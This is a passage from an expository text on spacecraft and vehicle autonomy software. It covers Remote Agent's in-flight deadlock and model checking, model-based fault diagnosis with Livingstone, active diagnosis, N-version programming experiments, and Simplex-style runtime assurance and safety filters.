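| 1 | Finds the counter still at 7 and decides to wait | Running | 7 |
| 2 | Paused | Signals event 1 | 8 |
| 3 | Paused | Goes to sleep until event 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep until event 1 | Asleep | 8 |

Threads A and B are now deadlocked. A will signal event 2 only after event 1 wakes it, and B will signal event 1 only after event 2 wakes it, so neither can continue. If B had signalled a moment earlier, A would have seen the counter at 8 and carried on, and if B had signalled a moment later, A would already have been asleep and the signal would have woken it.

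### Model checking

The engineers at Ames found the 1997 error by model checking, which explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. A state consists of the values of all the variables and the position of each process in its code. Starting from the initial state, the checker follows every step that any process could take next. It stores the states it has visited to avoid repeating work. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated rule, it prints the sequence of steps that led there, which in the example above would be the four rows of the table.

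Checking each state once can take much less work than trying every order of events. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways but have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. If the order does not affect the variables, the checker has at most 121 states to visit. Variables can multiply that number. A single 32-bit counter has more than four billion possible values, so engineers have to remove or simplify most of a program's data before they can check it.

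The Ames group used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. One of its rules for the executive was

always (condition broken → eventually dependent tasks informed)

SPIN tests such a rule by searching for a counterexample, which in this case is a run where a condition breaks and the tasks are never informed. A model with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating some of them, so SPIN searches for a loop that the model can reach and where the tasks remain uninformed. The group's other rule was that every task must release its locks (its claims on entries in the table) before it ends.

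The journal article *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes this work, which took place in April and May 1997. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. Little of that time was computation, since SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

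The group found five errors using SPIN. Three broke the rule about informing tasks, one broke the rule about locks, and one was a harmless inefficiency. The lock error occurred because the programmers had protected a task's code against interruption everywhere except in the routine that released its locks. An interruption there could end the task with a lock still in place. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

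All five errors were also in the Lisp code. But the group had simplified the code informally, without proving that the model kept every error, so finding no errors in the model would not have shown that the program was correct.

The 1997 study covered only part of the executive, and it ended before the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight. Havelund and colleagues say they meant to evaluate model checking, not to validate Remote Agent, and lacked the resources to check everything. Many years later, Garret told CoRecursive that the executive's language was designed to rule out deadlocks and that the team had "a formal proof" that its safety properties held. The published study describes no proof that covers the whole executive. A guarantee for one part may still have given the team too much confidence in the rest.

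### The patch and the second run

The team quickly wrote a patch for the deadlock. By then Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives, and the team designed a six-hour scenario overnight to cover the rest. They built and tested it, together with the patch, in about ten hours. The Deep Space 1 project accepted the new scenario but refused to send the patch.

The managers considered the patch insufficiently tested, because the engineers had hardly looked for side effects. The engineers understood the deadlock, and the managers thought it very unlikely to recur within six hours. Even if it did, the team had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives. The review board had often reasoned in the same way before the flight.

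Their decision to go ahead was better supported than their estimate of the risk. The estimate rested partly on thousands of clean runs on the ground, but those runs would have made the first deadlock look very unlikely too. The order in which threads run is highly sensitive to the computer's operating environment, so ground tests were a poor guide to how often the error would occur in flight. The backup procedure was a better reason to go ahead because it did not depend on that estimate.

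Nayak and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that the patch was never sent. In some popular accounts, including *Very Remote Debugging*, the team fixed the running code on the spacecraft.

The deadlock did not return during the six-hour run on Friday 21 May, but another unexpected problem occurred. A message about the ion engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state was wrong from then on. The team had known that lost messages could cause such errors, but had considered the fix, sending each reading repeatedly, beyond the scope of the experiment. Unlike the wrong estimate that preceded Hitomi's breakup, this one did no harm, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

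### A weekend search for the error

On the same Friday, the Ames model-checking group received the executive's source code and a challenge to find the deadlock. They knew that the failure involved an exchange of signals between two processes, but not where in the code it occurred. They called this a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with the engineers who had already found the deadlock.

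One half of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines from a subsystem. Lowry gives the subsystem's length as 10,000 lines in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. On Saturday they passed the suspicious lines to the other half without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second half had written a small model in Java. Their own program, Java PathFinder, translated the model for SPIN, which reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

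The result is good evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error before the flight. The group already knew that an error existed and roughly what kind it was. People in both halves also recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search.

Simplifying the code still required judgement. In the Java model, the event counter went back to zero after every third event. This kept the number of states small, but nobody had proved that it preserved all the errors in the original program. The group later built a tool that replaced such counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a thread's record equals the current count. It used automated logic to keep every behaviour of the original program, but it sometimes added impossible behaviours that caused false alarms.

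Better tools also reduced the labour. Lowry reports that one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. At those rates, the 10,000-line subsystem would have taken one person about 333 days in 1997 and ten in 2002.

### Success or warning?

The developers counted the experiment as a complete success because Remote Agent met all its objectives in 35 hours of flight. The quick recovery is the best support for their view. Nayak, then deputy manager of the project at Ames, told JPL that without onboard planning, a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. He was not a neutral judge, but the dates support his claim, since the executive stopped on Tuesday and a new scenario was running on Friday. People still had to find the fault and choose the new goals, but with the planner they didn't have to write and check every command.

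Remote Agent could meet "all objectives" without being reliable, because an objective such as replanning after a failure only required it to do so in flight. The simulated faults were also easier than the real surprises. The planner handled the unexpected asteroid file well, but Remote Agent could neither detect nor repair its own deadlock, and it had no protection against the lost message. Its model described the spacecraft, not the software in which both faults occurred.

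The deadlock also points to a gap in the testing. Bernard and colleagues had focused their formal tests on the models of Deep Space 1 and relied on those tests to exercise the general-purpose programs that used the models. They concluded that these programs needed thorough checks of their own, with formal methods where appropriate. The checks would be expensive, but later missions could reuse the programs and share the cost.

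## How can a controller find out what has broken and recover?

Livingstone was the part of Remote Agent that diagnosed faults. Most spacecraft use fixed rules for this job. These rules respond to symptoms, and different faults can cause the same symptom.

### Fixed rules and their limits

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA imaging satellite launched in 2000, carried rules of this kind. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, by Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, describes one that protects the battery. The software sends a warning if the state of charge is below 85% for three readings in a row, so a single false reading does not trigger it. If the charge is between 30% and 70%, the software runs a stored sequence of commands that switches off equipment and puts the satellite into safe mode.

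The power system's processor holds a backup rule in case the main one fails to act. This processor cannot switch off equipment elsewhere on the satellite, so if the battery voltage falls below 25.2 volts, it overwrites the state of charge with a false value of 50%, which triggers the main rule. The main rule contains no record that the backup depends on it. An engineer who narrowed the main rule's range to between 30% and 45% would disable part of the backup without changing the backup rule itself. Hayden and colleagues warn that managing such dependencies poorly could have severe consequences.

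Most of EO-1's rules check a single measurement. If a shared power supply fails, many of these rules trip at once and none identifies the supply as the cause. They also cannot distinguish a broken part from a broken sensor. Some rules are wrong in certain situations. One trips when the satellite starts to turn towards the Sun with its instrument covers open, but that turn is safe in the Earth's shadow. Operators disable the rule for the manoeuvre and have to remember to re-enable it afterwards.

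Adding rules covers more faults but creates more possible interactions. The 208 rules on the Mercury orbiter MESSENGER form 21,528 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but someone has to check. EO-1's developers left out some rules because they did not have the resources for the engineering work. A response that nobody has checked properly can also do more harm than the fault, as Hitomi's safe mode did.

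### Reasoning from how healthy parts behave

Instead of matching symptoms to responses, software can start from a description of how the machine should work and calculate which broken parts would account for the readings. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave this idea an exact definition. Let SD be the description of the system, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

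SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {not AB(c) : c not in Δ}

contains no contradiction. In words, the observations make sense if the parts in Δ are broken and all the others work. "Minimal" means that no smaller selection from Δ would also do.

Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. The inputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1. The circuit gives 1 and 0, so both are wrong. There are three diagnoses:

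- gate X1, whose output affects both digits
- gates X2 and O1, which produce the sum digit and the carry digit
- gates X2 and A2, where A2 supplies an input to O1

The diagnoses with two gates are minimal because neither gate alone could explain both errors.

Checking every possible set of gates would take 32 tests here, and more than 10²⁴ for a machine with 80 parts. Reiter's method instead uses conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. If X1 and X2 both worked, the sum digit would be right, so at least one of them is broken. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, the carry digit would be right, so at least one of those three is broken. Every diagnosis must include at least one part from each conflict, and the three diagnoses above are the minimal sets that do.

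This definition suits unanticipated faults better than a list of rules does. The description has to cover only healthy behaviour, and an abnormal part may do anything, so nobody has to list the ways a gate can break. But the description must represent the parts and their connections correctly. Reiter proves that a diagnosis exists only if the observations are consistent with the description when no part is assumed to be healthy. If two wires have fused but are separate in the description, the calculation may identify a healthy gate as faulty or find no diagnosis.

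### How Livingstone searches

Reiter's definition does not identify the most likely diagnosis, and it gives little guidance on repair, because an abnormal part could do anything next. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes how Livingstone deals with both problems. Livingstone's model gives each component a few modes. The electronic driver that operates a valve, for example, can be on, off, failed, or in a fault state that a reset will clear. The model uses coarse terms such as "flow" or "no flow" to specify what must be true in each mode, so small numerical errors in the model do not cause false diagnoses.

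Each component can respond normally to a command or move to a failure mode, and every such change has a probability. After a command, Livingstone searches as follows:

1. It assumes that every component responded normally, which is the most probable case, and compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings.
2. If they disagree, it finds a conflict, as in Reiter's method.
3. It tries the next most probable combination of modes, skipping any that leaves a known conflict in place.
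4. It continues until it has found enough consistent combinations or the remaining ones are too improbable to matter.

Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft that JPL engineers had defined as a scaled-down version of Cassini. The model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations of modes. In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked 4 to 16 of these combinations and took at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time.

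Choosing a recovery is a similar search, but it ranks options by the resources they use instead of by probability. Cassini had two main engines. Latch valves in their fuel lines could open and close repeatedly, while pyro valves could change position only once. If the left engine overheats, the spacecraft can supply fuel to the right one by opening latch valves and firing two pyro valves. Other routes use more pyro valves, which consume more power and cannot be reset. Among the sets of commands that should restore thrust in every state the spacecraft is likely to be in, Livingstone chooses the one that uses the fewest resources. It plans only one step ahead, so other software has to plan repairs that need several steps in order. *Model-based reconfiguration* develops the same parallel between diagnosis and recovery from Reiter's theory, replacing the label "abnormal" with a label for parts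 to reconfigure.

Livingstone, together with the planner and executive, got the simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn within a one-hour window, despite at least half a dozen failures. Some of these were unanticipated bugs in the simulator, which makes the test more relevant to unexpected situations than most tests with planned faults. But Williams and Nayak don't say what the bugs were, and a bug is much easier to handle if its effects match a fault already in the model, such as a stuck valve.

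### A valve that may not have opened

An invented example shows how the probabilities work. A controller commands a fuel valve to open, but the flow sensor reads zero. The chance that the valve has stuck closed is 0.01, and the chance that the sensor has died, so that it always reads zero, is 0.002. If the faults are independent, there are three explanations:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Share after the reading |
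|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck, sensor working | 0.01 × 0.998 = 0.00998 | 83.3% |
| Valve open, sensor dead | 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00198 | 16.5% |
| Valve stuck, sensor dead | 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 | 0.2% |

Each explanation guarantees a reading of zero, so the reading does not change their relative odds. The controller applies Bayes' rule by dividing each prior by their total, 0.01198, to get the updated probabilities. A stuck valve remains about five times as likely as a dead sensor.

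The accelerometer then shows that the engine is producing thrust. Fuel must be flowing, so the valve is open, and the only explanation left is a dead sensor, which the controller should ignore. If the controller had acted on the first reading, it would have opened a backup fuel line unnecessarily. That might do little harm with a latch valve, but with a pyro valve it would use up a part that the spacecraft could need later. When a repair is irreversible and there is time, it can be better to wait for more evidence, even if one explanation has an 83% share.

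### A fault that is missing from the model

Now suppose ice blocks the fuel pipe, and the controller's model doesn't include pipe faults. The flow sensor reads zero and the engine produces no thrust. A dead sensor would not stop the engine, so the only single fault in the model that fits is a stuck valve, and the controller is almost certain of this wrong diagnosis. Switching to the backup line may still work if the ice is near the valve, because the backup line bypasses that section, but it fails if the ice is in a pipe that both lines share.

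Engineers can prepare for such cases by giving components an "unknown" mode, which fits any behaviour. Suppose they add one for the pipe with a probability of 0.0001. A stuck valve is still 100 times as likely, so the diagnosis does not change. An unknown mode needs a low probability because otherwise the controller would favour it as the explanation for every ordinary fault. In tests on electronic circuits, Williams and Nayak gave it a probability of 0.002 and the familiar faults 0.099.

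The unknown mode becomes useful when the familiar explanations require a coincidence. Suppose the valve also has a position switch, which gives a false reading once in a thousand times, and the switch shows that the valve is open. A stuck valve now requires a false switch reading as well:

stuck valve and false switch reading: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

unknown fault in the pipe: 0.0001

The unknown fault is now ten times as likely, assuming it would always stop the flow. The model does not include this assumption, because an unknown fault could have any effect. If the fault stopped the flow only half the time, it would be five times as likely. Williams and Nayak acknowledge that such probabilities are difficult to estimate and need more research.

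An unknown mode can therefore help the controller detect that something is wrong with the pipe and switch to another one, but not work out that the cause is ice, that a heater would help, or that the same ice may be forming in the other pipe. It also covers only components in the model.

### Livingstone 2 in orbit

In 2004 NASA uploaded an improved version, Livingstone 2, to EO-1. Unlike the original, it could keep several explanations and revise them as later readings arrived. The Space.com article *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* puts the cost of the experiment at $500,000. That was far less than Remote Agent's $8 million, but Livingstone 2 covered only the satellite's two imaging instruments and its data recorder, and it relied on planning software already on board.

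*Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes 17 test scenarios for the diagnostic system Livingstone 2, 15 of them with a simulated fault. The engineers altered as few readings as possible to imitate each fault. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it included the true fault and every other explanation it gave was also possible. Livingstone 2 passed 16 scenarios by the end of the experiment. Even when it passed, it did not always identify a single fault, because it often could not tell whether a part or its sensor had failed.

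One scenario closely resembles the valve example. An instrument cover opened, but the sensor that should have detected this still read "not fully open". Livingstone 2 listed two explanations, a failed sensor and a cover stuck halfway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a different sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so a failed sensor was the only remaining explanation.

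The engineers expected Livingstone 2 to fail in one scenario. In ground tests, the satellite had commanded a data gate to open and then to close before any reading could show whether it had opened. By the time the reading arrived, the gate was closed, as it should have been, so Livingstone 2 missed that it had never opened.

The engineers also ran the software for at least 143 days in total, during which the satellite took about 15 sets of images a day. No real fault occurred in the equipment the software was monitoring, but it raised two false alarms. One occurred while the recorder was sending data to the ground, because Livingstone 2 received the recorder's readings but not the commands that explained them. The other occurred because an overloaded processor delayed the notice of a command, whose effect appears in the log 0.3 seconds before the command. The conclusion of *Lessons Learned*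 describes the longest run, 55 days, as free of false alarms, but the paper's table of results records this alarm at the end of that run.

These results show that a diagnosis program can run on a satellite for months without causing trouble. They provide little evidence of how well it would find real faults, and none about recovery, because the engineers did not fly the part of Livingstone 2 that recommends repairs. EO-1 had few spare parts that such repairs could use.

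The choice of equipment also made the task easier. Imaging instruments suit the model because they have distinct states, such as open and closed. The engineers left out attitude control and power because their behaviour varies continuously, but errors in attitude estimates destroyed both Schiaparelli and Hitomi. Livingstone 2 also had to wait eight to 40 seconds for readings to arrive and settle, whereas Schiaparelli's software shut down its thrusters after only three seconds.

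Sandra Hayden, who led the project, told Space.com that software like Livingstone might have saved Mars Polar Lander, because the altimeter would have contradicted the touchdown signal. This is plausible, but only if the model had included the relationship between altitude and touchdown. The lander's engineers had already written a requirement to ignore the leg sensors above 40 metres, and Hayden and colleagues report that it never reached the software specification. A model could have left out the same fact. With a model, though, engineers need to state such a fact only once for the software to apply it to many faults.

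### Choosing actions that reveal the fault

EO-1 got the decisive reading because its imaging schedule happened to include a command to close the cover. A controller can also choose a command specifically to help identify a fault, which engineers call active diagnosis. If a spacecraft fires two thrusters together and turns less than it should, repeating the command will not show which thruster is weak, but firing one alone may.

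Such a test could cause a collision if the system is close to an obstacle. Researchers at Caltech developed an algorithm for this situation called s-FEAST (Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree Search). An earlier conference paper, *Bayesian Active Sensing for Fault Estimation with Belief Space Tree Search* (2023), had treated fault estimation as planning under uncertainty, where the controller chooses inputs that help it quickly identify sensor and actuator faults.

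To infer a thruster fault, the controller needs an estimate of how the spacecraft moved, but that estimate comes from sensors that may also be faulty. s-FEAST therefore estimates the motion and the faults together. It keeps a probability for each combination and updates these probabilities after every sensor reading.

Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes an algorithm that selects the course of action most likely to identify the fault while avoiding danger. The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures. Each action starts a branch, which splits according to the sensor readings that might follow. With five actions and four distinguishable readings at each step, a tree six steps deep has 20⁶, or 64 million, end points, so such a search has to concentrate on promising branches.

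A chance constraint sets the limit on danger. In general form, it is

P(collision | readings so far, planned actions) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest acceptable probability of a collision. For example, let δ be 1%. The readings so far give an 80% probability that thruster A has failed and a 20% probability that thruster B has. A proposed test would cause a collision with a probability of 0.1% in the first case and 4% in the second. The total risk is

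0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.88%

so the controller may carry out the test. If the two faults were equally likely, the risk would be 2.05%, and it would have to find a safer test. An absolute ban on any possible collision would often rule out every action, including doing nothing, since noise and faults always leave some risk.

The Caltech team tested s-FEAST on a model spacecraft that floats on air bearings over a very flat floor with almost no friction. *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance* reports that the algorithm identified faults safely while the model was on a collision course with a model comet. The team also ran extensive simulations and proved that the algorithm's choices converge to the best possible ones. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Space Cortex* that s-FEAST found faults faster and avoided collisions more reliably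 than simpler methods, both passive ones, which do not choose actions for diagnosis, and greedy ones, which consider only the immediate gain. An adapted version also worked on a tracked ground vehicle.

This evidence comes from a laboratory, where real thrusters and sensors on the model provide a harder test than simulation alone, but the flat floor allows movement in only two dimensions. James Ragan, the lead author, says that s-FEAST takes over all of the spacecraft's computing power during an emergency. Much simpler work sometimes fully loaded EO-1's processor.

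The calculated risk also depends on the list of faults being complete. If a fuel leak is pushing the spacecraft sideways but the model includes only weak thrusters and bad sensors, the algorithm will assign the probability to those faults instead. The true risk of a test calculated at 0.88% could then be much higher.

A controller can also run active diagnosis before an emergency. Caltech suggests using s-FEAST to check a spacecraft before a critical manoeuvre. A short test firing might have exposed Hitomi's wrong thruster settings while the satellite was still stable.

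### Restarts and alternative software

After diagnosing a fault, a controller usually recovers by working around the broken part. Switching to an exact copy of a faulty program does not help, because the copy contains the same mistake, which is why Ariane 5's backup unit failed. But a controller can often repair the program's current state, such as a corrupted value in memory or two processes waiting for each other.

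A restart clears that state. It is a good remedy if the fault depends on rare timing, as Remote Agent's deadlock did, because the same timing is unlikely to recur at once. It does not help if the same input will cause the same error again. Livingstone's models can include a restart as one of the possible repairs. The faulty valve driver in Williams and Nayak's example returns to normal after a reset, so the search can compare resetting the driver with opening a backup line.

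EO-1 had a real software fault during one of its long runs. A file disappeared from temporary memory while the planning software was using it, which halted the planner and its associated programs. The processor then needed a cold start, or complete restart. Livingstone 2 did not model these programs, so it could not have diagnosed the cause. Hayden and colleagues described software diagnosis as largely unexplored and suggested extending the models to cover the autonomy software.

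A restart also erases the program's record of the machine's state. Livingstone 2 cannot determine its starting state from sensor readings, so its model must begin in the same state as the satellite. Operators could start it only when EO-1's instruments were idle, because starting it at any other time would have caused false alarms. A lander whose computer restarts during descent has to recover its position and speed within seconds, using sensors that may have contributed to the problem.

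If a restart fails, a controller can switch to another program that does the same job by a different method. For instance, if a camera system cannot recognise craters in long shadows, the lander might estimate its position from radar and measured acceleration. The second method may be less accurate, but it will fail under different conditions. The methods have to use different information. Two programs that calculated Schiaparelli's altitude from the same wrong estimate of its attitude would both have concluded that it was below ground, even if their code was different.

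The controller must also detect when the first method has failed. In most of the incidents in Prokop's catalogue, the program kept running but gave wrong output, so the controller needs an independent check on the result to decide when to switch to another method. For example, it could compare the estimated altitude with the time since the parachute opened.

### Language models and learned recovery

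Recent research has added language models to these older methods. Touma and colleagues designed AI Space Cortex for a lander on an icy moon such as Europa. Such a lander would have a limited battery and could communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours in every 85, so waiting in safe mode for instructions would use up much of its short operating life. The system therefore has to choose where to dig, collect samples and handle faults with little human help.

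Language models in the system interpret telemetry and images and help to decide where and when to take samples. Fault diagnosis depends mainly on MONSID, a separate program that compares the lander's behaviour with a model of the lander and isolates the source of any discrepancy. A task executive, which moves through defined states, then selects a recovery. It may repeat a command, restart a component, or recalibrate a damaged robot arm. Recalibration measures how the arm now moves and corrects the controller's model of its joints, so the arm can move accurately again without physical repair.

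The team tested the combined system in a laboratory at JPL, using a lander and robot arm and introducing faults during sampling. MONSID isolates the faults and the executive chooses among prepared recoveries, so success in these trials is not evidence that a language model could do either job alone. Touma and colleagues also cite research on satellite images in which models that combine vision and language had broad knowledge but poor spatial reasoning, a serious weakness for software that has to move an arm near rocks.

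A language model might suggest a cause or a repair that nobody put in the fault model. For example, it might connect a cold pipe and a blocked flow to a heater that someone had switched off to save power. But it might also propose a plausible cause that is false, and it lacks the consistency check that Livingstone applies to every explanation. It would be safer to use the language model only to propose explanations and repairs, and to test each one against a physical model and further readings before acting. Engineers could measure what the language model adds by running the same lander with and without it, using faults that are absent from MONSID's model.

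## How can a system contain a bad decision?

A check on a command can prevent harm even if nobody knows why the controller chose it. Engineers can run several controllers and compare their answers, or let one controller act freely until it is about to put the plant in an unrecoverable state. If it is still unclear what to do after these checks, the machine can stop or ask a person. An unexpected situation can break the assumptions behind any of these methods.

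### Programs written separately can fail together

On Ariane 501, the backup unit ran the same program as the active one and failed in the same way. N-version programming is meant to avoid such shared failures. Programmers working separately each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority answer. As with a reactor's voting channels, the full benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

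In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

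The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one version failed. If versions i and j fail at rates pᵢ and pⱼ, independence predicts roughly

1,000,000 × (sum of pᵢ × pⱼ over all pairs) ≈ 127

such inputs, about a tenth of the actual number. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Programmers who had never discussed the task made similar mistakes. The program had to detect when three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and according to the preliminary analysis, these shared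 faults affected versions from both universities.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result, objecting that the student programmers had used a casual process with too little testing. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance.

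*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. The reply also cites a later NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

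That replication is the best answer to the complaint about casual programming. Voting can still help, though, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. By their figures, an average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and an average group of three on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. Independent failures at the same rates would have given about 0.0001%. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have gained a real improvement but overestimated it by a factor of about 40.

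Testing cannot easily show that very reliable programs fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion runs. At one run per second, a joint failure would take more than 300 years to appear, on average. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace them.

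The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors, since otherwise the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no answer is also a failure. For a control system, whether it is a failure depends on whether the plant has a safe state. Knight and Leveson report that Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling and turned the signals red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. A lunar lander whose engine controllers disagree at 100 metres has no safe state to switch to.

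The experiment suggests that having separate programmers write backup software is not enough, which strengthens the case for giving a backup its own method and information. Even a backup with both can fail if the specification omits a requirement. Twenty-seven teams working from a specification that omitted the rule about Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors could all have left that rule out.

Cost used to be the main practical objection to writing many versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with the idea again. But versions from one model could contain the same errors, much as the students' versions did, so researchers would need to measure how often they fail together too.

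### A trusted controller in reserve

Voting requires a majority that is right. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed, needs only one controller that engineers can trust, and that controller does not have to be good at the job. It has three parts:

- A capable controller runs the plant most of the time. It may be a neural network or a program that changes every month, and nobody has to prove it correct.
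- A simpler controller stands by. It may be slow or wasteful, but engineers have analysed it thoroughly.
- A monitor decides which of the two controls the plant.

The monitor's rule uses a recovery region R, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. Every T seconds, the monitor calculates all the states the plant could reach in the next T seconds, whatever the capable controller does. If they all lie in R, the capable controller keeps control. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the simple controller at once, because by the next check the plant may have left R. It should hand control back only when the plant is well inside R, or the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary.

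This rule doesn't depend on what is wrong with the capable controller. A deadlock, a bad training set and a mistyped setting all trigger the same response if they push the plant towards the edge of R. The protection is weaker against faults in anything the two controllers share. If they use the same false state estimate, the monitor can report that the plant is inside R when it is already outside. The reserve controller can also be faulty, as Hitomi's safe mode was.

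Engineers call the wider family of such monitors runtime assurance. Much of the recent interest in it comes from the use of learned controllers, which are hard to check in advance. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) write that formal proofs about neural networks remain limited to small state spaces and short time horizons. They therefore combine ground tests with two in-flight protections. A watchdog monitors the inside of the network for signs that its performance is about to degrade, and runtime assurance enforces hard limits on what the spacecraft does. They applied the framework to a learned attitude controller that was later tested in orbit.

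### Switching and filtering

Simplex switches between whole controllers. A safety filter, another form of runtime assurance, keeps the capable controller in use and changes its commands only when they would break a limit, and then as little as possible.

A common way to build such a filter starts with a safety margin h(x), a number that is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command u only if

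dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where dh/dt is how fast the margin would change under that command and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. This is the control barrier condition. In words, the margin may shrink, but never faster than a fixed proportion of what is left. With α = 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre per second. The margin after t seconds is then at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

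Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller requested:

minimise |u − u_requested|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

If the requested command is allowed, the filter passes it on unchanged. A filter usually disturbs the task less than a switching monitor, which can replace a good plan with an emergency manoeuvre because of one bad command. But a filter needs a model of how every possible command changes the margin, and the designer has to show that at least one command within the actuators' limits will always satisfy the condition. A switching monitor is often easier to analyse, since engineers only have to know what one simple controller will do.

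### A vehicle that cannot brake as expected

Suppose a robot vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/(2b) = 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres

where v is its speed and b its braking. A switching monitor can leave the main controller alone until the obstacle is 25 metres away, then apply the brakes fully. It needs a little more in practice, because the vehicle covers another metre for every tenth of a second of delay.

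For a filter, let d be the distance to the obstacle and the margin h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Working out dh/dt turns the barrier condition into a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ b(α·h/v − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the filter intervenes gradually.

| Distance at 10 m/s | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 2 m/s² |
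| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −1 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

Now suppose an unnoticed fault halves the braking to 1 m/s². The vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, but the switching monitor still waits until 25. The speed at impact is

√(10² − 2 × 1 × 25) = √50 ≈ 7 m/s

The filter doesn't prevent the crash either. If the vehicle holds its speed until the filter intervenes at 45 metres, and each braking command produces half the expected deceleration, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

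Both devices worked as their designers intended, and the proof behind each is still correct. They protect the vehicle from bad commands, but they assume that the brakes work properly and that the measured speed and distance are right.

The monitor could detect the fault by comparing actual braking with expected braking, but it may do so too late to stop the vehicle. After one second, the vehicle has slowed to 9 m/s instead of 8, which reveals the fault, but it now needs 40.5 metres to stop and has only 15.5. A short brake test on an open road would have revealed the fault in time. Designers could also assume braking of 1 m/s² from the start. The monitor would then handle this fault, but it would interrupt healthy vehicles at twice the distance, and it would still fail if braking fell to 0.5 m/s².

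### Fighters that pull themselves up

The US Air Force has used a switching monitor on some F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the capable but unproved controller here, and may lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target.

According to Air Combat Command, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with an onboard terrain map. If the path would hit the ground, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and starts a climb at 5 G, five times the force of gravity.

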